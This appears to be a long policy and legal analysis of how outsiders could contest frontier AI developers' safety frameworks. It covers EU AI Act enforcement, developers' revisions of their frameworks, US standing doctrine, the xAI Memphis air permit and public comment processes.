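The European Commission, unlike the state attorneys general, can tell a developer that its safety measures are inadequate. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models, require safeguards and impose fines. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million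 or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Most leading developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Meta refused to sign, saying the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Companies that refuse the code must still obey the Act.

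The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires more than the American laws do. A company that signs the code must have a "state-of-the-art" framework and justify in it the criteria it uses to decide that a risk is acceptable. The company must finalize the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it, so the regulator should have the first version about a week before launch. For every update, the company must record what it changed and why.

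The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish only a summary of the framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. This limit matters less for the largest developers because California requires them to publish the framework itself on their websites, where Europeans can also read it.

If the biologist lived in Lyon and had no business with the developer, she could not formally complain to the European Commission about the developer's handling of biological risk. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts these complaints, but only from businesses that have built their own systems on another company's model. The Commission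 also has a tool for whistleblowers who work with model providers.

An outsider might still hope for a formal decision to challenge, but the European Commission would prefer to avoid making one. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and describes fines and restrictions as options if discussions are not enough. Discussions may well be the quickest way to fix a faulty test, but they also mean that a developer can change its safety practices under pressure from a regulator without any outsider learning what the regulator asked for or let pass. If the Commission did issue a decision, the developer could appeal to the EU courts, while an outsider would first have to meet a strict test for standing.

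### How developers changed their frameworks

The advocacy group ARI complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that developers can revise their safety commitments "at will". The revisions since 2025 support this claim, although some strengthened the developer's framework.

OpenAI published a new version of its framework on 15 April 2025, which removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk that the company tracked. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment, but it did not offer the public a chance to object.

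Anthropic's framework required stronger protection against theft for models above a certain level of danger. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed the framework so that this protection no longer had to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The public had about a week to notice the change and object before the release, and Anthropic had no obligation to consider objections.

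Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision mostly added commitments. It covered models that could manipulate people on a large scale and models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down.

The biggest retreat came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its framework with a third version. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not make a model safe enough by its own standards. The new version dropped that unilateral commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the risks of its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, the world might end up less safe. That argument has some force, and opponents might have lost on the merits, but they had no forum in which to make their case before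 the change took effect.

By then California's SB 53 was in force. When a large developer makes a material change to the framework the law requires, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may learn of the change only after it has been made. By contrast, when a reactor's owner wants a small increase in power, the neighbours have 30 days to request a hearing.

It is also unclear which documents the rule covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. If the rule covers only the compliance framework, the company can loosen the voluntary policy without having to justify the change under this rule. SB 53 would still forbid the company to make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

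### The federal government's part

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system for examining new models (Executive Order 14409). Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The White House has since said it will keep the design secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a critical commentary by an AI policy consultant. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

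The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI came while the government was still designing this system. De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access, under unpublished criteria. ARI makes a broader claim, that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". De Mooy names only these two cases, which don't quite amount to "regularly", but both accounts agree that the criteria are secret.

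An outsider would struggle to contest these interventions. The executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the government issues no licence that a court could annul. A person who thought the government had let a dangerous model through would not know what standard it had applied. They could request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts properly classified material.

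The export control order was at least a formal decision. But if it was issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it would be difficult to challenge, because Congress exempted decisions under that act from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary judicial review. A constitutional claim would still be possible.

De Mooy asks for published thresholds, a fixed time limit, written reasons and an appeal to another government authority. These would make the system much fairer to developers. She would also have the government publish annual statistics on its reviews and tell the public promptly when it restricts a model, but the appeal would be for the developer. Her other main concern is for universities, hospitals and banks, which lost a critical supplier without warning when the government shut down Anthropic's models. These customers could point to a concrete loss, which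 is harder for people who fear a model's release because the harm they fear has not happened and may never happen.

ARI's own proposal would give the power to stop a model a firmer legal basis. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A judge would then review the order against public standards. The government would bring the case and the developer would defend it, so a member of the public who wanted an order would still have to persuade an official to seek one.

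The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 relied instead on voluntary commitments by companies. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Audits could begin sooner under the accord than under the Illinois law, but the accord creates no legal duty that outsiders could enforce. If a company missed the December deadline, the administration could complain or apply pressure, but everyone else could only criticise.

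### The air permit in Memphis

AI companies do face public hearings over their data centres, which are large industrial sites and may need local approval for their buildings, water or power. The best-known case concerns Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in south Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its Grok models.

The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them without an air permit. Local officials treated them as temporary equipment that did not need a permit. In January 2025 the company applied to the Shelby County Health Department for a permit to keep 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a public-interest law group, published aerial photographs showing 35 on the site.

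The department held a public hearing at a local high school on 25 April 2025. Hundreds of people came, many from Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood already polluted by other industry. Residents talked about asthma and other illnesses in their families and asked the department to refuse the permit. Justin Pearson, who represents the area in the state legislature, also spoke against it.

On 2 July the department granted the permit for the 15 turbines. The residents had failed to stop the project, but the county could now enforce limits on the turbines' emissions of pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde. As at Oyster Creek, the staff might have required these limits anyway.

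In June, the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, had formally notified xAI that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act over the turbines that had run without a permit. After the department's decision, opponents appealed to the county's air pollution control board. They argued that the law required xAI to get a permit before installing the turbines, and that the department should have considered all of them together instead of only the 15 in the application. In April 2026, the NAACP sued xAI in federal court over turbines serving another of its data centres, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

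The turbines met all four conditions for a challenge. The department could grant or refuse a permit, opponents could scrutinise the application, the neighbours breathed the exhaust, and a board could hear their appeal. This process did not cover the models that the turbines powered. A speaker could have asked whether Grok might help somebody build a weapon, but the department had no authority to refuse an air permit on that ground, and clean-air law gave it no standard for judging the answer.

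xAI did have a document on that subject. At the time of the hearing its frontier AI safety framework was still a draft, which the company had published in February 2025 and promised to revise within three months. It missed its own deadline and published the final version in August, seven weeks after it received the air permit. That version needed no permit, and no authority held a hearing on it.

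## Who could have standing to challenge a frontier AI safety plan

Residents of south Memphis could contest xAI's turbines because they breathed the exhaust. To contest the company's safety framework in federal court, they would have needed an injury caused by the framework and a law that let them sue over it. No US law lets private people sue over whether a frontier AI safety framework is adequate, so judges have not had to decide who counts as injured by an inadequate one.

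Suppose Congress requires an agency to approve each developer's framework and lets anyone with standing ask a federal court to annul an approval. The agency then approves a framework that includes no test of whether the model can help someone design a pathogen. The table lists nine kinds of challenger who might object.

| Challenger | Injury | Link to the framework | What a ruling could fix |
|---|---|---|---|
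| Users | Money spent on a product less safe than the developer promised | Good if they relied on the framework | A refund or a corrected promise |
| People already harmed | Illness, bereavement or financial loss | Good if the missing safeguard caused the harm | Compensation, but seldom the framework itself |
| The developer's workers | Retaliation for reporting a danger | Weak, since the employer's conduct caused it | Their job or pay |
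| Data-centre neighbours | Polluted air, noise or pressure on water supplies | Weak, unless the site depends on the approval | The site's permits, and possibly the approval |
| US states | Emergency costs, or loss of power to enforce their own AI laws | Speculative for the costs, direct for the lost power | The approval, or the state law's validity |
| Membership groups | Whatever their members suffer | The same as for the members | The same as for the members |
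| Competitors | Sales lost to a rival that spends less on safety | Fairly direct | The rival's advantage |
| People abroad | A risk of death in a global catastrophe | A long chain of events | The approval, if the law protects them at all |
| Everyone | The same risk, or lack of information that the law makes public | A long chain for the risk, a short one for the information | The approval, or publication |

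### Challengers with an injury today

The people with the clearest injuries often want something other than a safer model. De Mooy describes business customers who were cut off when the government shut down Anthropic's models. These customers could easily show a loss, but they would complain that the government had been too strict.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a unanimous Court that people whom a regulation restricts almost always have standing to sue in federal court. Standing is much harder to establish for people who object to lax regulation of someone else, because their injury depends on how that other party behaves. If an agency ordered a developer to add a pathogen test, the developer could sue at once, while a person who wanted the agency to require the test would have to prove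 far more.

In the same opinion, the court accepts that bad regulation of a business can injure its customers and competitors. A user who bought access because the developer's framework included a promise to test for pathogen risks could probably sue if the promise was false. But federal courts assess standing separately for each claim, so a user with standing only to complain about billing could not add a claim about pathogens. In NRC hearings, by contrast, a neighbour who has standing because of a radiation risk may raise any objection that could defeat the licence. If an AI agency copied that rule, a customer with standing on one issue could contest the whole framework.

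Past victims have a good claim to compensation but a weaker claim to change what the developer does next. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Adolph Lyons, whom Los Angeles police had choked during a traffic stop, could seek damages but not an order restricting chokeholds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack might also struggle to show that they were likely to be attacked again. Frameworks also concentrate on catastrophes, so many of today's victims, such as families who blame a chatbot for a suicide, would be complaining about harms the frameworks do not cover.

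People living near a data centre might have a stronger case for standing than the Memphis hearing suggests. Like the opponents of Duke Power's reactors in 1978, they could rely on ordinary environmental harm. They could argue that the model cannot run without the agency's approval, and that the turbines would not burn gas without the model. Their case would be weakest on redress, because annulling the approval would not reduce the pollution if the company could run another model on the same computers.

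A competitor would understand the missing test better than almost any other challenger, but it might also sue just to slow a rival down. In 1999 a federal appeals court let the NRC exclude the waste company Envirocare from hearings on its competitors' licences. The NRC had reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act protects people from radiation and does not protect companies from competition. Congress could exclude AI companies from each other's cases in the same way, but that would shut out some of the best-informed critics.

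### A disaster that has not happened

Most people who worry about a weak framework fear a future catastrophe, and federal courts are reluctant to grant standing based on future harms. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group sued to make the US government consider endangered species when it funded projects overseas. Two members had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return, but they had no definite plans, so the Supreme Court found no imminent injury.

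The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) were lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who feared that the government would intercept their conversations with contacts abroad. The Court ruled against them by five votes to four because the harm was not "certainly impending". Their claim relied on guesses that officials would target those contacts, use the disputed legal power to do it, get a judge's permission, succeed in the interception, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations.

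Someone who challenged a plan for omitting the pathogen test would have to show an equally long chain of events. The test would have to reveal a dangerous ability, and the developer would have to respond with a safeguard that it would not otherwise have added. Without that safeguard, a stranger would have to use the model to make a pathogen, release it, and infect the challenger. In its 2024 decision, the Court accepted injuries that depend on other people's choices only when those people will react predictably, which terrorists rarely do. The chain would be shorter if the missing test concerned whether a model could escape its developer's control, because no terrorist would be involved, but a judge might still find the escape speculative.

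The nearest precedent on a global catastrophe is discouraging for challengers. Walter Wagner wanted the US government to write an environmental impact statement on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that he feared could destroy the Earth. The Ninth Circuit dismissed his concern as a "speculative fear of future harm" in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It added that the European laboratory CERN controlled the collider, so an order against the US government would not stop it.

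The point about CERN would not apply to an agency whose approval the developer needed. The point about speculation might apply, although the decision is not binding precedent and the facts differ. Physicists had studied the collider and judged it safe, while AI developers write safety frameworks because they think their models might become dangerous. A challenger could cite the developer's own framework as evidence that the threat is credible.

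*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) leaves some room for such a challenge. A credit agency had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let those people claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the risk that the agency would send out their reports was not enough. But the Court also said that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can support a request for an order to prevent the harm. Someone contesting a framework would seek such an order, so the dispute would be over whether the risk is imminent and substantial enough.

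People who lack standing do not gain it just by forming an organisation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's 2024 case, doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decision to loosen its restrictions on the drug mifepristone. The associations argued that they had standing because they had spent money studying the drug and campaigning, but the Court said that a group "cannot spend its way into standing". An AI safety institute that paid for its own pathogen tests because the developer had run none would lose for the same reason.

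The doctors argued that they would have to treat more patients with complications. Kavanaugh replied that doctors have never been able to challenge looser safety rules simply because more people might then need treatment. A hospital that expected to treat the victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would probably lack standing for the same reason.

A membership group can sue on its members' behalf if one of them could have sued alone. *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) made this harder for groups that rely on statistics to show that a member was harmed. The Forest Service had exempted small fire-rehabilitation projects from its public comment process (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*). The Sierra Club, one of the groups that sued, had more than 700,000 members, and some of them would almost certainly have visited an affected forest. By five votes to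 four, the Court refused to rely on that likelihood and required harm to "at least one identified member" (quoted on the legal review site Jotwell). Losing the right to comment was not enough unless the loss threatened some concrete interest of that member.

### Harms that everyone shares

The U.S. Supreme Court has been more receptive to widespread harms that are already under way. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), it allowed Massachusetts to challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Climate change affects everyone, but the state was already losing coastal land it owned to rising seas. Five justices agreed that Massachusetts had standing, partly because states deserve "special solicitude" in federal court. They also relaxed the redress requirement because Congress had given the state a procedural right to challenge the agency. Massachusetts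 needed to show only "some possibility" that a ruling would make the agency reconsider in a way that reduced the harm.

A state contesting an AI framework could use the argument about redress, but it would have no injury comparable to the eroding coast. It could predict higher spending on hospitals and emergency services. In 2023, however, the Court held that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to challenge federal immigration enforcement policy, and observed that federal policies often have indirect effects on state budgets. A state would have a much stronger case if the federal approval overrode its own AI law, because losing the power to enforce a law is a direct injury to the state.

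*Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) offers individuals a route to standing. A group of voters wanted the commission to treat AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors and spending. The Court held that voters suffered a real injury when they could not get information that the law required to be public, even though millions of other voters lacked it too.

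If Congress required developers to publish their frameworks in full, and one left out its chapter on biological risk, a reader could make the same argument. *TransUnion* has since narrowed that argument, so the reader would also have to show that the missing chapter had some practical consequence. A hospital deciding whether to use the model could probably do so, but a merely curious reader might not. On this ground, the court could order the company to publish the chapter but not to run a better test.

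The Court has never fully settled how to treat a harm that injures everyone. In 1973 it warned that denying standing because an injury is widely shared would leave nobody able to challenge the most harmful government actions. In 2024 it said that the absence of any other plaintiff is no reason to grant standing, because some questions should be left to the political process. The two statements are compatible if the first covers only real, present injuries. But if a catastrophe would be hard to reverse, a lawsuit that had to wait for a present injury could come too late to be useful.

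### Putting numbers on the risk

One federal court has accepted a very small statistical risk as an injury. The Environmental Protection Agency had allowed farmers to keep using some methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, claimed that the agency had allowed too much new production, and the group's expert predicted that this would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers.

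The D.C. Circuit judges first dismissed *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) because they found the yearly risk to NRDC's members trivial. They changed their minds when the agency's own expert told them a lifetime figure made more sense. They accepted that the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer was between 1 in 200,000 (the industry's estimate) and 1 in 129,000 (the agency's). At those rates, two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would get cancer because of the rule.

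Two invented examples show how AI risks might compare. Neither is a forecast.

**Illustration 1.** If an AI-assisted attack that would kill 50 of 340 million Americans has a 1% chance of happening each year, one person's yearly risk of dying in it is 0.01 × 50 ÷ 340 million, or about 1 in 680 million. A group with 500,000 members could expect about 0.0007 of them to die in such an attack each year.

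**Illustration 2.** An event that would kill a tenth of humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. One person's yearly risk of dying in it is 1/10 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of deaths in the same group is five a year.

The next table converts both to the lifetime scale the court used, assuming an 80-year life, a constant yearly risk, and deaths spread randomly across the population.

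| | NRDC case | Illustration 1 | Illustration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Nonfatal skin cancer | Death | Death |
| Lifetime risk to one person | 1 in 129,000 to 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 8.5 million | About 1 in 1,250 |
| Expected victims among 500,000 members | 2 to 4 | 0.06 | 400 |
| Chance that at least one member is a victim | More than 90% | About 5.5% | About 0.8% |

The risk to one person in Illustration 1 is about 40 to 65 times lower than the risk the court accepted for standing, although death is a much graver harm than a curable cancer. In Illustration 2, the risk is at least 100 times higher than the one the court accepted, and even one year of it exceeds the lifetime figure in the NRDC case.

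The last row reverses the order. The D.C. Circuit generally requires a "substantial probability" of injury. The skin cancers met that test comfortably because they would occur separately across the population, so it was close to certain that some member would get one. In Illustration 2 the deaths would all come at once or not at all. The group's average of five deaths a year comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance that about 50,000 members die and a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that nobody does. If a court asks how likely it is that any member will be harmed, the attack that kills 50 people looks about seven times more threatening than the catastrophe that kills 800 million.

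Both illustrations also favor the challenger, because they use the whole risk, while a court would count only the part that the disputed approval adds. If the missing test would have prevented a tenth of the danger in Illustration 2, the lifetime risk a court would count for each person falls to about 1 in 12,500, which is still well above the NRDC figure. Under the same assumption, it falls to 1 in 85 million in Illustration 1.

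The two sides would also be unlikely to agree on the size of the risk. In the NRDC case, both sides relied on a model built by the agency's expert. No comparable model exists for the chance that an AI system helps to cause an epidemic or escapes control, and expert estimates differ enormously. A judge could reasonably hesitate to let a case depend on the challenger's preferred estimate.

The precedent is also weaker than it looks. The judges declined to say whether a numerical approach was right, and noted that federal appeals courts disagreed about small risks. A year later, the campaign group Public Citizen challenged a federal standard for tyre-pressure warnings in cars, claiming that the standard exposed its 130,000 members to more accidents. The D.C. Circuit (2007) asked for evidence that the standard substantially increased the risk and that the resulting risk was substantial. The D.C.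 Circuit (2008) found the group's new evidence insufficient and dismissed the case.

*Summers* came after all of these decisions. NRDC could try to distinguish it because all NRDC members bore the same small risk of cancer, while in *Summers* only the Sierra Club members who visited particular forests could be harmed. An AI catastrophe resembles the cancer case in this respect, so a group could name any of its members as a person at risk.

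NRDC won on standing but lost the case. It had relied on decisions made by the countries in the ozone treaty, and the court held that these were not law that US judges could enforce. Someone who relied on a developer's voluntary promises could lose for a similar reason.

### Everyone or no one

The NRC's 50-mile presumption avoids arguments about small probabilities because it is based only on the threat to neighbours if an accident happens. At a nuclear plant, distance identifies people who have something to lose and keeps their number manageable.

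Applied to AI, the same reasoning could give standing to everyone or to nobody. If the event in Illustration 2 happened, everyone on Earth would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying. That is plainly a realistic threat, so the presumption would give standing to 8 billion people. If the attack in Illustration 1 happened, each American would have a 1 in 6.8 million chance of dying in it, and the presumption might give standing to nobody. Distance does not help decide who has standing in either case, unless the attack has a predictable target.

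Lawyers for a developer would reply that a risk shared by everyone is a political matter. A licensing board took roughly that view in 1992, when, according to the NRC history, it said that a petitioner could not rely on a "generalized grievance" shared about equally by a large class of citizens. But the board's examples were an interest in good regulation or in cheap energy, which are very different from a 1 in 10 chance of death. Sharing a danger with everyone else does not make it smaller for any one person, although it does mean that the danger can't be used to decide who should speak.

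### Opening the hearing, and the problem of appeals

Congress could open an agency's hearings to people who would lack standing in federal court, because the constitutional limit on standing does not bind agencies. A law could let any adult or qualified group file a specific objection to a frontier AI framework and receive a reasoned ruling.

An outsider who loses and wants to appeal to a federal court must show an injury. Congress can say who may appeal, but it cannot waive this requirement. In 2002 a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought by Jon Gettman, who had asked the Drug Enforcement Administration to loosen its restrictions on marijuana. The law entitled him to petition the agency, but the court held that this did not give him standing to contest the agency's refusal.

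Developers would not have this problem, because an order to add a pathogen test would cost the company money, so it could appeal every ruling it lost. The outsider could appeal only with a separate injury that courts recognise. An agency that wanted to stay out of court would then be safer ruling for the developer, and over time courts would rule on AI frameworks only in cases that developers had brought.

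Challengers could reduce this imbalance by contesting a plan together. A federal court generally needs only one challenger with standing for each request, so an expert group could raise its objection in a joint case with a state whose AI law the approval had displaced. If Congress copied the rule that only parties to the hearing can contest an NRC licence in court, both would have to join at the hearing.

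Congress could also give outsiders a financial stake. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the government and keep part of the money recovered. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that these people have standing because Congress has in effect assigned them a share of the government's own claim. A similar law could give private people a share of the penalties when they sue a developer for violating its AI framework. It would work better against developers that violate their frameworks than against those whose frameworks are too weak, and some judges doubt that the Constitution allows private people to enforce the government's claims at all.

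State legislatures have more freedom, since the constitutional test does not bind state courts. California's courts, for example, sometimes let citizens without a personal injury sue to make officials perform a public duty. That would help little under the state's current AI law, which lets the attorney general choose whether to act. A legislature that wanted citizens to use this route would first have to give officials a duty to act.

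### The European climate case

European judges have had to consider who can bring a case over a danger that threatens everyone. KlimaSeniorinnen, a Swiss association of more than 2,000 women with an average age of 73, and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They said heatwaves endangered older women in particular.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) begins from a rule against *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anybody may bring on behalf of the public. In some earlier cases, the court had accepted people who had only a legitimate personal interest in ending a situation. The court said that this test could cover "virtually anybody" in the case of climate change, and so would not limit who could bring a case.

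The court therefore set a high bar for individuals, who must face intense exposure to climate harm and have a pressing need for personal protection. All four women failed to meet it. The court accepted that heat is especially dangerous for older people and had affected some of the women's quality of life, but it found no critical medical condition that reasonable precautions could not relieve.

The association succeeded. To bring a climate case, a group must be lawfully established, have a dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely qualified and representative. It does not have to show that at least one member could have sued alone, which *Summers* requires in the United States.

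The European Court of Human Rights favoured groups because climate cases are complicated and expensive, and a ruling affects many people who are not in court. It also reasoned that those who will suffer most, including future generations, have little influence on decisions made now. It then ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to regulate emissions adequately, and had denied the association access to a court.

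Most of this reasoning would also fit an association formed to protect people from catastrophic AI risks, but the court may not extend it. In January 2025, the court ruled on the illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste near Naples in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*. ClientEarth, an environmental law group that intervened in both cases, points out in *Victim or not* that the outcome on standing was the opposite of the Swiss one, because individuals who lived in the polluted area could complain and associations could not. The judges treated the Swiss rule as a response to the special features of climate change. An AI catastrophe looks more like climate change than like a local waste dump, but an association would have to persuade the court of that.

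Later climate cases have not made the route much easier. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* argues that the Swiss ruling effectively shuts out individuals. In a case about Norwegian oil exploration, the court set out procedural safeguards that governments owe people before approving such projects. But according to Verfassungsblog (2026), it applied them with restraint.

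The court also hears complaints against governments, not companies, and is reluctant to let people sue foreign governments. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, the court refused to let young people in Portugal bring a climate complaint against 32 other countries. A French association could perhaps argue that France had failed to protect its residents from dangerous AI, but it could not use this court against the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

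The Aarhus Convention makes it easier for groups to establish standing than the human rights convention does, because it presumes that a qualifying environmental organisation has an interest in a project. The court attributed this difference to the treaties' purposes, since Aarhus is meant to promote participation and the human rights convention to protect individuals. Aarhus also forbids discrimination by citizenship or place of residence, which would matter for a technology whose dangers cross borders. It does not cover AI safety as such, but a legislature could copy its approach by presuming that groups dedicated to preventing severe AI harm have an interest in developers' frameworks.

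### Substitutes for distance

A legislature that copied the Aarhus Convention would still have to decide which groups or people have standing. A 2013 study cited by the European Court of Human Rights found that EU countries variously required groups to have a relevant purpose, activity in the area, years of existence, a minimum membership, public support, a democratic structure or non-profit status. Some also required the group to be close to the site. All of these criteria except closeness to the site could be used for AI.

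**Expertise.** Admitting people with useful knowledge is the best way to catch errors. But copying the NRC's rule on discretionary admission in full could keep every expert out, because the rule requires someone else with standing to open the hearing first, and for AI there might be no such person. The 1992 board considered opening a hearing for a petitioner who lacked standing. It decided that the hearing would not serve a "discernible public interest" because the NRC's staff and the applicant were already dealing with the issues. An AI agency could sensibly apply the same test, but it would give the agency an easy excuse to refuse hearings.

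An expertise test also requires deciding who counts as an expert. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work or have worked for the developers, or depend on them for access. A panel might also prefer conventional opinions to correct ones. It may be better to judge the objection than the person. The NRC's test for contentions does this, and in the Holtec case it kept out even the challengers who had standing. An AI agency could let anybody file and rely on a similar test, if it had the resources to read every objection.

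**A membership threshold** is simple to apply and gives some evidence that a group speaks for others. But it measures how well a group is organised more than what it knows. It can also shut out nearly every group, as Sweden's 2,000-member rule did before the *Djurgården* ruling. KlimaSeniorinnen would have met that rule, but the human rights court treated membership as one sign of representativeness among several and set no minimum. A developer's allies, as well as its critics, could also easily reach a fixed number through free online sign-ups. A low threshold combined with checks on funding and governance would be harder to abuse.

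**A lottery** would treat people equally when thousands are equally exposed to a risk, and would make it difficult for an organised group to capture the hearing. But random selection is a poor way to find a capable litigant, because the winner might have no interest in the case and not know how to question an engineer. A lottery would work better for reducing the number of objections that had already passed a test of substance, though it could still discard the best one. Grouping similar objections and choosing a lead challenger for each group would lose fewer good objections.

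**A designated representative.** A legislature could instead name an official to object on everyone's behalf. This would settle who may object without having to determine who is most at risk. The official could also represent people abroad or future generations if the law said so. The law would need to state explicitly whether the official may appeal. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the federal official who oversees compensation for injured dock workers could not appeal against a decision merely because he thought it wrong, since Congress had not clearly authorised him to.

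A single representative can also decline to act. A federal official who answers to the president might drop a case that embarrassed the administration, and a state attorney general might avoid suing a large local employer. If nobody else had a right to object, that decision would end the challenge. A law could guard against this by requiring the representative to decide by a deadline and give written reasons for any refusal, and by letting qualified groups file if the representative refuses.

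## Comment periods and hearings on AI safety plans

A right to object to a frontier AI safety framework is worth little if nobody has to respond to the objection. US agencies often ask for public comments, but whether they must respond to them depends on what they are asking about.

### When an agency has to reply

An agency's duties to commenters are strongest when it is making a general rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, it normally has to publish the proposed rule, let the public comment, and respond when it issues the final version. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that the agency must consider every relevant point but need not change the rule in response to each one. The agency has to respond only to significant comments, which the D.C. Circuit described in a 1977 broadcasting case as those that raise a relevant point and would require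 a change in the rule if the agency accepted them.

A court can suspend a plan if the agency ignores such a comment. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state lines. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the Court thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer them properly. Most comments have much less effect. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets reactor companies support their applications with data from government demonstration projects. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the agency received 136 submissions. In response, it clarified that applicants must still meet every legal requirement and gave examples of the information they could use.

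An agency does not have to respond to comments on a request for information or on voluntary draft guidance, because neither is a proposed rule. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, asked for comments on its draft guidance about preventing the misuse of powerful models. The Harvard-based GETTING-Plurality Research Network objected in its *GETTING-Plurality Public Comment on U.S. AI Safety Institute Guidance* that the draft let developers set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. It wanted developers to publish criteria for blocking or reversing a release early in a project. It also asked for more guidance on openly released models. The institute's second draft, which was still voluntary, covered those models, though other commenters had also raised the subject.

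In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Vistra Operations Company LLC, and Energy Harbor Nuclear Generation, LLC* (2026), a notice about the Perry reactor in Ohio, gave the public 30 days to comment on whether a licence change posed a significant hazard. The agency promised to consider the comments but not to answer them. Anyone who wanted a ruling had to file a separate request for a hearing within 60 days. A comment period on a single AI developer's framework would resemble this one, so a legislature that wanted commenters to get answers would have to require them by law.

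### What came of the AI consultations

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three government consultations on AI. They listed who responded, examined how each government advertised the consultation and what background material it supplied, and looked for evidence that officials used the responses.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Models whose weights anyone can download | A national AI roadmap |
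| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 are public | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of public submissions) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| What followed | A published response after five months | A report after four months | The final roadmap after six days |

The researchers concluded that officials in all three countries failed to respond to what they heard. Colombia is the clearest case, because its final roadmap kept the structure and content of the draft, although the science ministry told the researchers that it had incorporated the public's contributions. The US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Its report did not show how the comments had shaped it. Anonymous commenters had strongly favoured leaving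 downloadable models unrestricted, and the report advised against restricting them for the time being, but the researchers could not establish whether the comments had influenced that advice.

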